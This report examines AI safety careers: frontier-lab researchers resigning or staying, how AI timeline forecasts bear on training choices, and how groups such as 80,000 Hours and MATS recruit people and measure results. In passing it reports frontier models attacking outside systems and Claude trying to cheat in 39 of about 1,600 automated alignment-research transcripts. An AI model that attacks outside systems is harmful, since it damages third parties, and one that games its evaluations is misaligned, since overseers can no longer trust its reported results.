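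Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees are more concerned. He said researchers can nudge AI systems towards better behaviour but have no reliable way to align them.

Hubinger and Marks were responding to Coxon a month before Bengio's appeal, so they weren't defending themselves against the advice to quit. In Nolan's view, their support set Coxon's warning apart from earlier ones. It was harder for outsiders to dismiss him as a disgruntled departing researcher when a senior colleague with a job to lose said he was right.

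Benton says many safety researchers he knows at these companies feel torn between leaving their posts to less conscientious people and taking part in enormous harm themselves. Interviewed by Booth (2026) in *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, Coxon instead described colleagues who had accepted the race as inevitable and were keeping their heads down, trying to make their own part as safe as they could.

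In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked for tools that would let people deliberately slow down automated AI development. Signing is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning, so a single signature is weaker evidence of conviction, but a company can't easily replace hundreds of researchers who agree with one another. Employees who leave can't sign the next such letter, and if all the most worried people followed Bengio's advice to leave, those who remained would find it harder to organise one.

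### Did the companies change course?

By the time Coxon resigned, OpenAI and Anthropic had already taken steps to pause some training while they investigated how their models had come to attack outside systems, so resignations that autumn can't explain the pauses. Nolan attributes them partly to the growing concern that the July letter expressed, though the attacks were an obvious reason to pause. The pauses were limited. OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

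The best evidence in favour of staying is that OpenAI shelved the launch of a new version of Astra at the end of September because the model failed the company's own safety tests. People inside the company had to design and run those tests. An outside campaigner couldn't have tested an unreleased model without the company's help.

Coxon's effect is easier to see in public debate than in company decisions. Company chiefs called for a slowdown that month, but the attacks and the employees' letter had also been pushing them that way. Coxon's warning did make it harder for them to avoid the subject. *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, by MIRI's president Nate Soares (So8res, 2026), describes a television interview in which Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans. Amodei turned to Coxon and insisted that Coxon's concerns weren't mainly about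 Anthropic. Coxon denied this almost immediately, and could do so freely because he no longer worked there.

The largest changes came later, at Anthropic. Zarkesh credits the company with bringing in outside evaluators, delaying the main training run for its next frontier model and moving a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety work. Another Chinese report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026) ("Departed Anthropic researcher: Amodei and Altman should sit down and talk"), says that at the start of December Amodei announced several measures to slow work on the next model. Zarkesh's letter appeared within days of that announcement and probably did little to bring it about. The earlier resignations may well have contributed, and so may the people who stayed, but nobody outside the company can tell how much each mattered.

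Insiders have also lost arguments. According to Zarkesh, Anthropic dropped its commitment to unilaterally pause capabilities progress under certain conditions, although it employed perhaps more safety-minded people than any rival. The most direct result of people leaving so far came in 2024, when OpenAI gave up the agreements that stopped former staff from criticising it. That was a narrow demand that the company could easily meet.

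In the weeks after Coxon's warning, Bernie Sanders was planning a bill to ban superintelligence, but politicians were also reacting to the July attacks. Benton notes that companies could face antitrust liability if they agree among themselves to slow down, an obstacle that staff can't remove from inside. An employee who persuades their managers may therefore still need a government to act before rivals can make a binding agreement.

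### Choosing between the exits and the desk

Employees who share these worries have four main options, and several people that autumn used more than one.

| Option | What the person keeps or gains | What they give up | Who did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave quietly | Time to think and freedom to choose the next job | Access, and the attention a public departure can attract | Zarkesh, for about three months |
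| Leave publicly | The chance to warn people as a recent witness | Access, and perhaps future jobs in the industry | Coxon and Robinson |
| Join an outside evaluator | Use of their safety skills, and independence from the company | Influence on daily decisions, and access that the company doesn't grant | Benton |
| Stay and press for change | Access, colleagues and a say in decisions | Independence, and some freedom to speak | Hubinger, Marks and the letter's signatories |

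Leaving quietly makes sense mainly when the next job is much better, because the departure itself changes little. Whether leaving helps depends on who, if anyone, fills the old post. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a safety researcher does 10 units of good a year inside a company and would do 6 at an evaluator that can't find anyone else for the job. If the company hires a replacement who does 7, moving produces 13 units in total and staying produces 10. If the company leaves the old post empty, moving produces only 6. The choices are equal when the replacement does 4.

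The choice also depends on whom the evaluator would otherwise hire. If it could have hired someone who does 5 units of good, staying produces 15 in total and moving still produces 13. Moving then does more good only if the displaced candidate finds other work worth more than 2 units. A safety researcher can ask the evaluator how long the post has been open, and can often guess whether their own managers would replace them. Moves like Benton's also become more valuable as companies give evaluators access, as Anthropic has begun to do.

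The value of a public resignation is harder to judge because its effect depends on luck and timing. Coxon spoke when recent attacks had made his warning believable and colleagues were ready to back him up. Resigning in public is probably worth it for people who have something specific to tell the public, or whose employer has stopped listening to them. A researcher who can still get a dangerous launch cancelled has more to lose by leaving.

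Leaving needn't end a person's influence over a company either. Paul Christiano, who helped invent training from human feedback, led OpenAI's alignment work before leaving. On 9 September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and its safety and security committee, which has the final say on safety decisions. When he joined, he warned that rapid progress could lead to an irreversible loss of control in the very near future. As a committee member, he has more formal power to stop a launch than he would as a staff researcher.

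## How do forecasts of advanced AI change a career plan?

Ordinary careers advice treats the early years as preparation that brings benefits over decades. This approach fails if AI systems soon do most of the work, or if people make the most important decisions about AI before today's students finish training. Paul Christiano had years of respected research behind him when he joined OpenAI's safety committee, but a student who starts today may not have that long. Advisers disagree about how much a career plan should depend on "timelines", their term for forecasts of when AI will reach some transformative level.

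### Work now or train first?

An invented example shows the trade-off. One person starts work now and does 1 unit of good a year. Another studies for four years, does no good in that time, and then does 3 units a year. At the end of each year there is a chance, *h*, that human work permanently loses its influence.

The first year's work counts in full, the second year's counts with probability 1 − *h*, the third year's with probability (1 − *h*)², and so on. Adding up all the years gives:

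Start now = 1 ÷ *h*

Study first = 3 × (1 − *h*)⁴ ÷ *h*

| Yearly chance that human work loses its influence | Start now | Study first |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 48.9 |
| 10% | 10 | 19.7 |
| 24% | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| 30% | 3.3 | 2.4 |

Because the course triples the student's output, it is worth taking if human work has more than a one-in-three chance of still mattering at graduation. That chance is 66% when *h* is 10%, but only 24% when *h* is 30%. The longer the training, the lower *h* must be for it to be worthwhile. If they also tripled output, a six-year doctorate would break even when *h* is 17% a year, and eight years of medical school when it is 13%.

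The example leaves out a good deal, and small changes to it move the break-even point a long way:

| Change to the example | Yearly chance at which the options tie |
|---|---|
| None | 24% |
| The student does half a unit of useful work a year while studying | 33% |
| The person who starts now learns on the job and does 2 units a year after four years | 16% |
| Work in the first four years counts three times as much as later work | 12% |

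In *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines*, Lawsen (2023), then an adviser at 80,000 Hours, wrote that a PhD is more like a junior research job than extra years of school. A commenter replied that early work was worth much more than late work, because the field was growing by perhaps 40% a year and ten people working for ten years achieve far more than a hundred people working for one. The commenter guessed that a year's work now could be worth three to ten times as much as a year's work a decade later. Lawsen answered that people working just before the transition to advanced AI will know much better what they are dealing with, and that experienced researchers may become more valuable as newcomers need direction.

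People may also achieve far more in the last year before the transition than in any earlier one, but this doesn't change the break-even point. Suppose an untrained person achieves an extra 10 units that year and a trained person an extra 30. The person who starts now is sure to be working when that year comes, while the student has a (1 − *h*)⁴ chance of working by then, so study is still the better choice whenever that chance is above one in three.

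Human influence also may not end in a single year. In a 2026 interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, the philosopher compares a new superintelligence to a brilliant graduate who has never had a job. He thinks it might need six months to 20 years to match people in senior posts, depending on the post. If he's right, some trained people would keep their influence for years after the forecast date.

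### Which forecast, and a forecast of what?

Todd gave his own sources in a May 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours about his new book, also called 80,000 Hours. When he visited the San Francisco Bay Area in February, several people with good records of forecasting AI gave about a 10% chance that AI would automate AI research during 2026. He also cited Jack Clark of Anthropic, who gives a 60% chance that this will happen by the end of 2028. Todd said many people at the frontier companies share Clark's view. They work directly with the technology, but their employers profit when investors expect rapid progress.

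Multiplier's 2026 newsletter essay *Timelines to what?* reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt sees roughly a 25% chance of full automation by September 2028 and a 50% chance by March 2031. Ord's median date for AI that could take over the world and has doubled the pace of scientific progress is 2038.

If the chance is spread evenly over the years, Clark's forecast implies about 29% a year, Greenblatt's 11–13% and Ord's 6%. Only Clark's would justify skipping the four-year course in the original example. Even Clark's figure overstates the case for haste, because AI can automate AI research without making all human work pointless.

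The Multiplier essay shows how a decision can change as someone thinks harder about timing. It considers a two-year master's degree in public policy that starts in January 2027 and makes the student 40% more effective until the end of 2036. If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2033, the student would accomplish exactly as much in seven years of work without the degree as in five years with it. If the student allows for many possible arrival dates, getting the degree is slightly better.

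The essay then considers when people will make the most important decisions, which may be well after AI passes a milestone. Greenblatt assigns about 15% of the importance to the years before 2029, 45% to 2029 through 2036, and 40% to later years. A student who misses the first period to get a degree loses 15 points, but a 40% boost from the degree in the second period is worth 18, so the degree is still the better choice. However, one person may have more influence if AI comes early, because fewer others will be working on the problem and it is clearer now which companies and politicians will matter. The essay's guess is that work before 2029 should therefore count three times as much as work in the following eight years, in which case the student would give up 45 points to gain 18.

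The author says that the figure of three may be quite wrong, since it comes from survey answers to a slightly different question. But the degree is a loss at any figure above 1.2, mainly because it raises the student's effectiveness by only 40%. A degree that doubled the student's effectiveness would break even at three.

### How Todd would advise a graduate and a senior official

Todd plans around three scenarios. In the first, people at the AI companies are right, and AI that can do most intellectual work arrives between about 2028 and 2030. In the second, shortages of computing power and other bottlenecks delay automated researchers until the early 2030s. In the third, current methods reach their limits and progress stalls, possibly for decades.

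A senior official should concentrate on the first scenario, because they can act now and have less to gain from further preparation. A new graduate should usually aim for the second. Todd told 80,000 Hours that someone who has spent ten years rising through government might help 10 or even 100 times as much as someone fresh from college. In the invented example, four years of preparation that multiplied a person's output by ten would be worthwhile if the chance of being too late was no more than 44% a year.

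Todd describes the best year to aim for as the point where a person's rising ability to help crosses the falling value of each contribution. Strictly, it is the year when the product of the two, weighted by the chance that AI arrives then, is highest. Either way, most young people should plan for a date somewhat later than the earliest plausible one, though Todd still wants them to move faster than he recommended ten years ago.

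A first-year student made a similar argument on the Effective Altruism Forum with invented numbers. Rushing into research would do 5 units of good if AI came soon and 2 if it came later, while patient study would do nothing if AI came soon and 50 units if it came later. The student would need to be about 91% sure that AI was coming soon before rushing made sense. That threshold depends mostly on the 50. If patient study were worth only 6 units, rushing would be better at any probability above about 44%.

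People can test whether they need more training by applying for jobs first. Todd suggests asking employers what a candidate should do over the next three months to have the best chance of a job, and then applying widely. Those who get an offer can skip the extra training, and the rest can spend a year or two learning a useful skill in whatever job teaches it best before trying again.

### Which skills does Todd expect to keep their value?

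80,000 Hours' *Which skills will be most valuable in the future?*, a chapter by Todd, recommends skills that are valuable today and fit at least two of these descriptions:

- AI finds them hard, usually because the work is messy and takes a long time to show results, as in running an organisation.
- They become more useful as AI improves, such as choosing research problems or checking the work of AI agents.
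- They produce something people would buy much more of if it were cheaper, such as healthcare or software.
- Other people can't learn them quickly.

An electrician who specialises in data centres does well on this test. A waiter at an expensive restaurant does less well, because many people could learn the job if its pay rose. Todd suggests that a student who could become a consultant look for office work that involves more management, social skill or judgement. He doesn't recommend that students become plumbers, because plumbers' wages start lower and may take a long time to catch up with office salaries.

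Todd also warns against leaving a job exposed to AI too early. When American banks installed cash machines, the number of clerks per branch fell from 21 to 13, but branches became cheaper to run and banks opened many more of them. The total number of clerks rose for about two decades, until online banking reduced it. He sees something similar in software, where engineers now spend their days reviewing code written by AI agents and say they are busier than before. In SuperDataScience's *How to Find Solid Career Ground in the AI Era* (2026), he advises people to keep moving to whatever bottleneck AI can't yet remove.

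It is risky to rely heavily on lists of skills expected to resist automation. 80,000 Hours notes that in 2017 experts expected social skills and creativity to resist automation the longest, yet many people now use AI for therapy. The safer advice is to prefer skills that transfer between jobs, such as management, and to be wary of very long training. Someone who mainly wants to reduce the risk from AI also has less reason to worry about whether a skill will be useful in the distant future, because they only need it through the transition to advanced AI.

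### Policy careers planned around recursive self-improvement

In mid-2026, a writer discussing policy careers on the Effective Altruism Forum expected AI to be able to do all AI research in about four years, with a 10% chance of this within one year. The writer thought nobody could sensibly plan a career beyond that point. They expected a policy career now to do most of its good in a few short periods when governments are suddenly willing to act, whereas an ordinary career might do about the same amount of good every year for 30 years.

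The writer compares a future AI crisis to the first weeks of the COVID pandemic in March 2020. Some of the people who mattered most had spent years writing pandemic plans, while others had no special preparation but were well placed and reacted fast. The writer recommends doing steady policy work now, while keeping enough contacts and free time to drop it when a crisis comes. On this view, it makes no sense to spend six years on a doctorate before doing any useful work. A year of preparation may be enough, because many policy questions about AI are so new that a newcomer can read nearly everything on one of them in a few months. The writer has seen many people become leading experts on a narrow subject within 12 months.

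Newcomers are told to study what those people did week by week, try many small projects and reconsider their plans every few months. They are also told to retry failed ideas, since a proposal that officials ignored in March 2026 might have interested them by August.

The surge of attention that September fits this account, since politicians who had shown little interest suddenly needed people with proposals ready. But the pandemic example also supports patient preparation, because somebody had to write the plans that others later used. Studying only the people who rose fastest leaves out everyone who tried the same things and got nowhere. A career depends on a few unpredictable moments, but that is no reason to skip training unless most of those moments will come soon. A very valuable final year didn't change the invented example for the same reason.

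The value of some policy work depends less on when advanced AI arrives. Delaney writes in *What timelines to act on* that US government policy work can matter on nearly all timelines. Governance work inside AI companies can matter even on very short ones, while policy work in China or in middle-sized powers suits medium or long ones. An American who can't decide between forecasts therefore has an added reason to prefer US policy work.

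### Plans that work for several dates

In *Broad timelines*, Ord (2026) argues that debating whether timelines are short or long is a mistake. He thinks experts disagree too much for anyone to plan around one date, and that most of them are individually unsure too. He is 80% confident that transformative AI will arrive between 3 and 100 years from now. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, who is known for expecting it early, gives an 80% range of 2027 to beyond 2050 for a similar milestone.

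A plan that takes several years can still be worthwhile despite uncertainty about when advanced AI will arrive. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a book that needs five years to have an effect keeps about 80% of its expected value. He almost didn't write *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, because he feared there wasn't time, but he now considers it one of the best things he has done. New organisations, research fields and senior government careers also take years to build. If an option that needs five to ten years to have an effect looks best before someone considers AI timelines, Ord guesses that it will still be the best about half the time after they do.

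The usual argument for focusing on early dates is that people can do more good in scenarios where advanced AI comes early. One commenter on *Broad timelines* agreed that forecasts should span a wide range of dates but thought most people should focus on the early ones, partly because work aimed at early dates usually remains useful if AI comes later.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, disputes part of this. It compares a scenario in which AI automates its own research by the end of 2027 with one in which it does so by 2035. With more time, the field can grow and people can understand the problem better. The note also estimates that a future in which humans keep control would be 30–50% more valuable in the later scenario, mainly because a small group would be less likely to seize power. So a person who could cut the risk of an AI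 takeover by 1 percentage point in the later scenario would have to cut it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the earlier one to do as much good. The note suggests that experienced researchers and policymakers can probably manage that and should focus on the earlier scenario. Donors are likely to do more good if AI takes longer, it argues, because new projects need time to absorb large sums.

These estimates depend heavily on judgement, including the authors' view that the growing influence of authoritarian governments would make a much later transition worse. But they match what Todd says about experienced people.

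In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord recommends that the field prepare for every plausible date while each person specialises. He thinks someone who can achieve something now should carry on, and someone with a rare chance to build an institution over ten years shouldn't abandon it. He also thinks people give too much weight to how foolish they would feel if AI overtook a long project, because a good decision can still turn out badly.

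### Leaving university early

Some students have already acted on forecasts that advanced AI will arrive very soon. Alice Blair enrolled at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2023 and later left because she feared that AI might kill her before she graduated, according to Futurism's *AGI In the Sky*. In the same report, Nikola Jurković argues that if AI will automate a person's career within a few years, each year at college is a year lost from that short career.

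That argument assumes the student can do useful work straight away. In the LessWrong thread *Should i drop uni, because of AI?*, someone who had left university because of AI advised others not to, unless they wanted to leave anyway. A commenter on *Dropping out isn't a plan* was happy for people to leave if a safety organisation had offered them a job, but worried about students who had neither the skills to be hired nor strong signs that they would learn them quickly. Another commenter thought this view undervalued the chance to step back and decide what to do, which many students have never had.

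Leaving university to start work on AI safety sooner can also delay that work. One forum user left after the first year to join a start-up and enjoyed it, but found after about two years that moving into AI safety would take more formal training, and went back to university.

In 2025, 80,000 Hours told people considering a switch to AI work that they could return to their old path if powerful AI took longer than expected. For students, that depends on how they leave. Many universities let students take a year or two off and return easily, but a student who gives up a scholarship or a visa may not get it back. A student who has only a forecast, and no firm offer of useful work, doesn't yet have anything to compare with finishing the degree.

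### Which safety jobs might AI take over first?

Technical safety research was once the standard choice for mathematically talented people worried about superintelligence, but AI systems can already do part of it. In the first of two experiments that Anthropic reported in 2026, a weak AI model had to train a stronger one, to imitate a future in which people supervise systems smarter than they are. A score of 0% meant that the stronger model did no better than its weak teacher, and 100% meant that it reached its full ability.

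Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that two researchers spent seven days improving existing methods for an alignment task and reached 23%. Nine copies of Claude then worked for five more days and reached 97%, at a cost of about $18,000. The methods were tested on small models, and the improvement did not carry over to one of Anthropic's production models, according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*.

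The second experiment, reported in Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, covered ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery. Claude repeatedly read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it and measured the result. Claude closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the behaviour. On deception it averaged 85%, while methods from six experienced researchers averaged 20%. The comparison was unfair to the humans, who had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their proposals after seeing results.

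This time the methods also worked on something close to a real product. In 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap in an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Anthropic didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training. A monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 research transcripts.

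Claude did well on problems that already had a scoring method. It mostly refined published ideas, and 98% of its proposals for the flattery problem used a single known technique. Anthropic concludes that the bottleneck in safety research is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing the tests. The company has an interest in finding that this works, since it hopes to use AI to make later AI systems safe. But the cheating and the disappointing production result also suggest that the field needs people who can tell a real improvement from a good score.

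The most exposed person is therefore a junior researcher who improves a method against a test someone else wrote, which is awkward because the field's training programmes mostly produce junior researchers. Someone who can design a convincing test for a danger nobody has measured is in a much better position. Todd told 80,000 Hours that METR, which measures how close AI is to automating AI research, had ideas for about 30 excellent projects but only enough staff to do one or two in the next quarter.

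Junior researchers usually learn to design good tests by running many experiments themselves. Ord points out that a researcher who hands a four-hour task to an AI system misses the understanding they would have gained by doing it. A newcomer can use agents for most of the routine work and still do some experiments by hand, though this is slower.

Outside research, AI will probably take over routine tasks first, such as summarising evidence and drafting background memos. 80,000 Hours expects people to be needed for longer where someone has to take legal responsibility or be physically present, and where institutions change slowly, which may include government. An AI system might write a good brief on chip inspections well before a senator would let it negotiate the bill. So a student choosing a course can apply the yearly discount to the skill it teaches instead of to human work in general.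 A student who spends four years learning to run standard experiments is much more likely to finish too late to use the skill than one who spends them learning to lead a team or work with legislators.

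## How do advocates change people's career plans, and does it work?

To get people to act on career advice, organisations that want more people working on reducing the risk from superintelligence have built a chain of services. It starts with videos for millions of viewers and ends with employers who hire a few of them. Nora, an invented 26-year-old software engineer, illustrates how someone might move through it.

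### From a video to a course

Nora first watches a 34-minute film about *AI 2027*, the scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo co-wrote. 80,000 Hours released it in July 2025 on a new YouTube channel and reported 5.1 million views by September. One of the video team's goals is to get people to change careers. The team started with a story because it thought strangers would watch one before they had any reason to trust the channel.

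She then finds 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to reduce AI risk*, a web page that collects articles on the dangers, career reviews and the job board. Nobody has selected her yet, and she has given only her time.

A large audience doesn't necessarily contain many future AI safety workers. Over two and a half years, 80,000 Hours spent $4.8 million on social media ads and YouTube sponsorships, and the results mostly met its expectations. But in 2025 it decided that the ads had cost too much for the number of promising users they brought in, and it planned to cut its marketing budget from about $3 million a year to about $1 million. The film could have the same weakness, since 80,000 Hours had not yet decided how to measure what its videos achieve.

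University groups influence many people's careers, but Nora has already graduated, so she applies for BlueDot Impact's online course on AGI strategy. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists it among the programmes that outsiders can join for free.

### A call with an adviser

After the course, Nora applies for a free advising call with 80,000 Hours. Huon Porteous, who leads the advising team, says the only two substantive questions on the form are which problems the applicant thinks are most pressing and which careers they are considering. Applicants who aren't mainly interested in AI have to meet a higher standard. During the call, an adviser talks through Nora's doubts and may introduce her to people in the field.

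These calls have become much harder to get. In 2020, 80,000 Hours held 284 calls and received 909 applications, or about one call for every three applications. In 2024 it held 1,317 calls and received 9,444 applications, or about one for every seven. It has since raised its standard again and now also approaches some talented people itself.

Callers in 2024 rated the usefulness of their call at 6.03 out of 7 on average, close to the 5.91 average in 2020. They clearly like the service, but a caller can find a call very useful without changing their plans, for example because it confirmed that their existing plan was sensible. The rating also excludes applicants who didn't get a call. 80,000 Hours once turned down Porteous himself, and he recalls that some of the rejections he received during his search for useful work took away all his momentum.

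80,000 Hours' page *Get free, personalised advice on your highest-impact career* also shows prospective callers testimonials from former ones. In one, the DeepMind researcher Zac Kenton says that introductions from the organisation played a big part in getting him an internship. His account is believable, but 80,000 Hours chose which former callers to quote.

### Fellowships and their alumni

Nora's adviser suggests a research fellowship, which Larkin calls the most common route into a research job for people outside the field. The main programmes differ in length and pay:

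| Programme | Length | What participants receive |
|---|---|---|
| ARENA, London | 4–5 weeks | Engineering training, with travel, accommodation and meals paid |
| ERA, Cambridge | 10 weeks | A stipend, mentoring, meals and travel |
| MATS, Berkeley and London | 12 weeks | $1,250 a week, housing or a housing stipend, a mentor and computing power |
| LASR Labs, London | 13 weeks | £15,000, food, an office and a place on a small research team |
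| Astra, Berkeley | 5 months | $8,400 a month |

Larkin cites a May 2026 LessWrong guide that gives acceptance rates of around 3–10% for the selective full-time programmes and about 1.6% for Anthropic's fellowship. If Nora had a 5% chance at each of five programmes and the decisions were independent, her chance of at least one offer would be 23%. But the programmes look for similar strengths, so the decisions aren't independent, and several rejections should lower her estimate of her chances elsewhere.

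MATS has published unusually detailed results. In 2024 it surveyed people who attended its first four programmes, which ran from the winter of 2021–22 to the summer of 2023. Of these, 72 (46%) responded.

- 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently.
- 54% had applied for a job since MATS and got past the first round. Of those who gave details, 64% had accepted an offer.
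- 68% had published alignment research during or since the programme, most commonly as a LessWrong post.
- 1.4% were working on AI capabilities. Two more people who answered late would have raised this to about 4%.

The first two figures add up to 78% of respondents working on alignment, but more than half of the alumni didn't answer. The true share could be anywhere from about 36%, if none of the others worked on alignment, to about 90%, if all of them did. Alumni who work on alignment are probably more likely to reply, so the true share may well be below 78%.

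The 78% also includes people with very different prospects. An independent researcher may have a promising project or may have failed to find a job. One respondent had been applying for safety jobs for years, found short-term grants too stressful and was starting to doubt that they would contribute much.

MATS also asked what would have happened without the programme, and 78% of respondents said a publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have existed. Combining the two answers makes the result look stronger than it is, because "possibly" is a much weaker claim than "probably". Some alumni also described drawbacks. One thought they would have become a better engineer by staying in their old job. Another probably wouldn't have gone into technical research without MATS, and was less than 70% sure that the change was for the better.

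An average can also miss a programme's largest effects. One respondent wrote that the evaluator Apollo Research would not exist without MATS. If that's true, Apollo may matter more than dozens of ordinary placements, but this example doesn't show how much another 100 fellows would achieve.

These alumni also entered a less crowded field than Nora would. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that applications to MATS rose roughly twentyfold in three years. MATS can now choose stronger applicants, so later groups may do better even if the programme helps them less.

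### Grants, vacancies and headhunters

When her fellowship ends, Nora could apply for a grant to continue her project. A grantmaker would judge the plan and her ability to carry it out. According to the publication Transformer, Coefficient Giving has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to universities, individual researchers and others working on advanced AI. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder.

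Nora prefers a salary, so she turns to the job board. Staff at 80,000 Hours select the vacancies, but anyone can apply. Critics object to the board listing jobs at frontier AI companies. In 2024, users clicked on vacancies 961,519 times, and 80,000 Hours knows of 142 people who found an opportunity that way, such as a job, grant or volunteer project. That is about one person for every 6,800 clicks. 80,000 Hours thinks the true number of people could be up to three times as high because many never report back.

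In late 2025, 80,000 Hours surveyed employers instead of users of its job board, so the results don't rely on job-seekers' memories. Its *Half-year update* reports that the survey of 91 organisations found about 181 new placements from the board. The 45 employers who gave usable answers said about 21% of their top candidates came from it, but it was also sending them more weak applicants than in 2024. The survey is good evidence that employers use the board, though without it they might have hired equally good people from the other 79% of their top candidates.

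80,000 Hours also suggests candidates to employers directly. It stopped in 2021, partly because early data suggested that advising was more cost-effective, and started again in 2023. By mid-2025 it had carried out 491 searches and knew of 24 placements that its work had influenced, about one for every 20 searches. In August 2026, it said that roughly half the people hired for the roles it tried to fill had never been in its database.

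For 15 of these placements, 80,000 Hours says the role would probably have stayed empty. Its evidence is that the employer wasn't otherwise considering the person, who hadn't applied by any other route. This makes it likely that the employer would not have hired that person, but it doesn't show that the role would have stayed empty, because another candidate may have been nearly as good.

Knowing people also helps applicants get hired. Alex Altair, who was recruiting for a small research team, told Transformer that vetting strangers who apply is extra work, whereas he can simply message someone he already knows. Nora has met mentors and other fellows who could recommend her. Her fellowship may therefore help her get a job even if it taught her little, but this advantage comes partly at the expense of applicants who know nobody.

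### What 80,000 Hours counts as success

80,000 Hours tries to measure how many people change careers because of it and how much good those changes do. In 2018 it gave points for "impact-adjusted" plan changes, with more points for changes that looked more valuable. In the list of problems in its annual review for that year, it admitted that it was hard to know whether it had a repeatable way to produce changes worth 100 points or more. A few such changes could therefore raise the total a lot without showing what another year of work would achieve. It also listed "demoralising some readers" as a problem.

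Much of the information has come from users. In an annual appeal, 80,000 Hours asked people to spend three to ten minutes explaining whether it had helped them have a larger impact and where it had fallen short. But satisfied users with a clear story have more reason to answer than people who read three articles and forgot them, or who left the field in frustration.

Nora could answer honestly and still be wrong about what caused her decision. She may remember the film because it came first, although a friend at work had been telling her about AI risk for a year before she decided. She also can't know what she would have done if she had never watched it. People who watch a film about the end of humanity already have some interest in the subject, and some of them would have entered the field anyway after reading a newspaper article six months later.

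The wording of a question can also change the answer a lot. According to 80,000 Hours, 59% of respondents to the 2024 survey of the effective altruism community (2,078 people) said that the organization was important for getting them involved. In *EA Survey 2022* the figure was 58%, although only 13.5% had first heard of effective altruism through 80,000 Hours. Respondents could choose several influences from a list. When the 2023 survey by a team that funds recruitment and training asked respondents to name the four strongest influences on their careers, without suggesting any, only a fifth named 80,000 Hours. The surveys covered different people, so the wording doesn't explain the whole gap, but people are much more likely to choose a familiar name from a list than to think of it unprompted.

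80,000 Hours also refers many of its own users to the community survey, which probably raises its share. People who gave up on effective altruism are less likely to answer. Even a representative survey would show how people joined the movement, and joining isn't the same as taking a job that reduces the risk from AI.

Outsiders can't check most of these estimates. When a reader asked about its cost-effectiveness, 80,000 Hours replied that it can't share much of its evidence, because it contains personal details or comes from other people's analyses. So funders may have seen better evidence than the public has. 80,000 Hours also publishes less detail than it used to. Its *Organisational reviews* says that short six-monthly updates have replaced the earlier in-depth reviews. In the last long review, 80,000 Hours warned that keeping the account brief had made it more positive.

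### One person, several successes

Suppose Nora gets a job at a safety nonprofit. 80,000 Hours can count her as a success because she used its job board. BlueDot, MATS and the donor who funded MATS can each count her too. All four may be right that she wouldn't have got the job without them, since each may have been necessary. But the field has gained only one person, and a donor who adds up the four reports will think it has gained four, each at about a quarter of the true cost.

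Donors could avoid this by dividing the total cost of all four services by the number of different people who ended up in the field. That would give the cost per person of the whole chain, but to decide whether to spend another million dollars on videos or fellowships, donors would also need to know where promising people currently get stuck. If MATS already rejects many excellent applicants, a film that attracts more of them achieves little.

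Advisers sometimes count career changes that never happen. High Impact Professionals, which helps people in mid-career, reported that it had checked its records and removed a few of these. An adviser who counts people's stated plans will make this mistake more often than one who waits until they have started the job.

Counting jobs is also only a rough way to measure reduced risk. Nora could spend three years on an approach that doesn't work, or she could join a safety team at a frontier AI company. MATS says alumni on such teams generally classify their work as alignment or control, but someone who thinks these teams help the companies race would count some of MATS's successes as failures. The Center for AI Safety's models count useful research instead of jobs, but somebody still has to judge which research is useful.

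### A better test

A fairer test would compare the people a programme accepted with those it narrowly rejected. Applicants just above and just below the cut-off have similar ability and motivation, so a later difference between them is more likely to come from the programme. An even better test would assign the last places by lottery among equally strong applicants.

In an invented example, 60 of 100 accepted applicants work in AI safety two years later, compared with 45 of 100 who narrowly missed a place. The usual report would credit the programme with all 60. The comparison suggests that it added only 15, so each additional person cost four times as much as the figure of 60 implied. With groups of this size, chance alone means the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 29 people. A programme would need to combine several years of applicants to get a useful estimate.

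Neither the 80,000 Hours review for 2023 to mid-2025 nor the MATS alumni report compares people the organisation accepted with people it rejected, though both organisations turn away enough applicants to try. They wouldn't need rejected applicants to answer a survey. MATS said it was tracing where every alumnus had gone to work, since this information is usually public, and it could do the same for people it rejected.

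The closest thing to this test is a pair of preregistered randomised trials by Animal Advocacy Careers, which advises people who want to help animals. *Evidence from two studies of EA careers advice interventions* describes both trials. One tested advising calls of about an hour, similar in style to those of 80,000 Hours. The other tested an online course of about nine weeks that ended with help in making a career plan. The charity warned that methodological difficulties keep the results from being very conclusive, and people who want to help animals may respond differently from engineers worried about AI. But the trials do show that a small careers charity can test its services with randomised trials.

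Even a well-run trial could overstate a programme's effect in a field with few vacancies. If MATS alumni take jobs that the rejected applicants would otherwise have taken, the alumni will do better and the rejected applicants worse, but no more people will be working on safety. The evaluator would also have to ask employers whom they would have hired instead, or whether they created extra posts because so many good people applied. An evaluator who compares applicants near the cut-off also learns little about the very strongest applicants, who may account for much of a programme's value.

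### How recruitment and shared beliefs support each other

Surveys of individual users miss the influence of the community as a whole. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), by a group of researchers then at Princeton, examines how people who share ideas from effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk form a lasting community with its own ways of producing knowledge. Shazeda Ahmed began the work in 2022, when money from Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX was flowing into the field.

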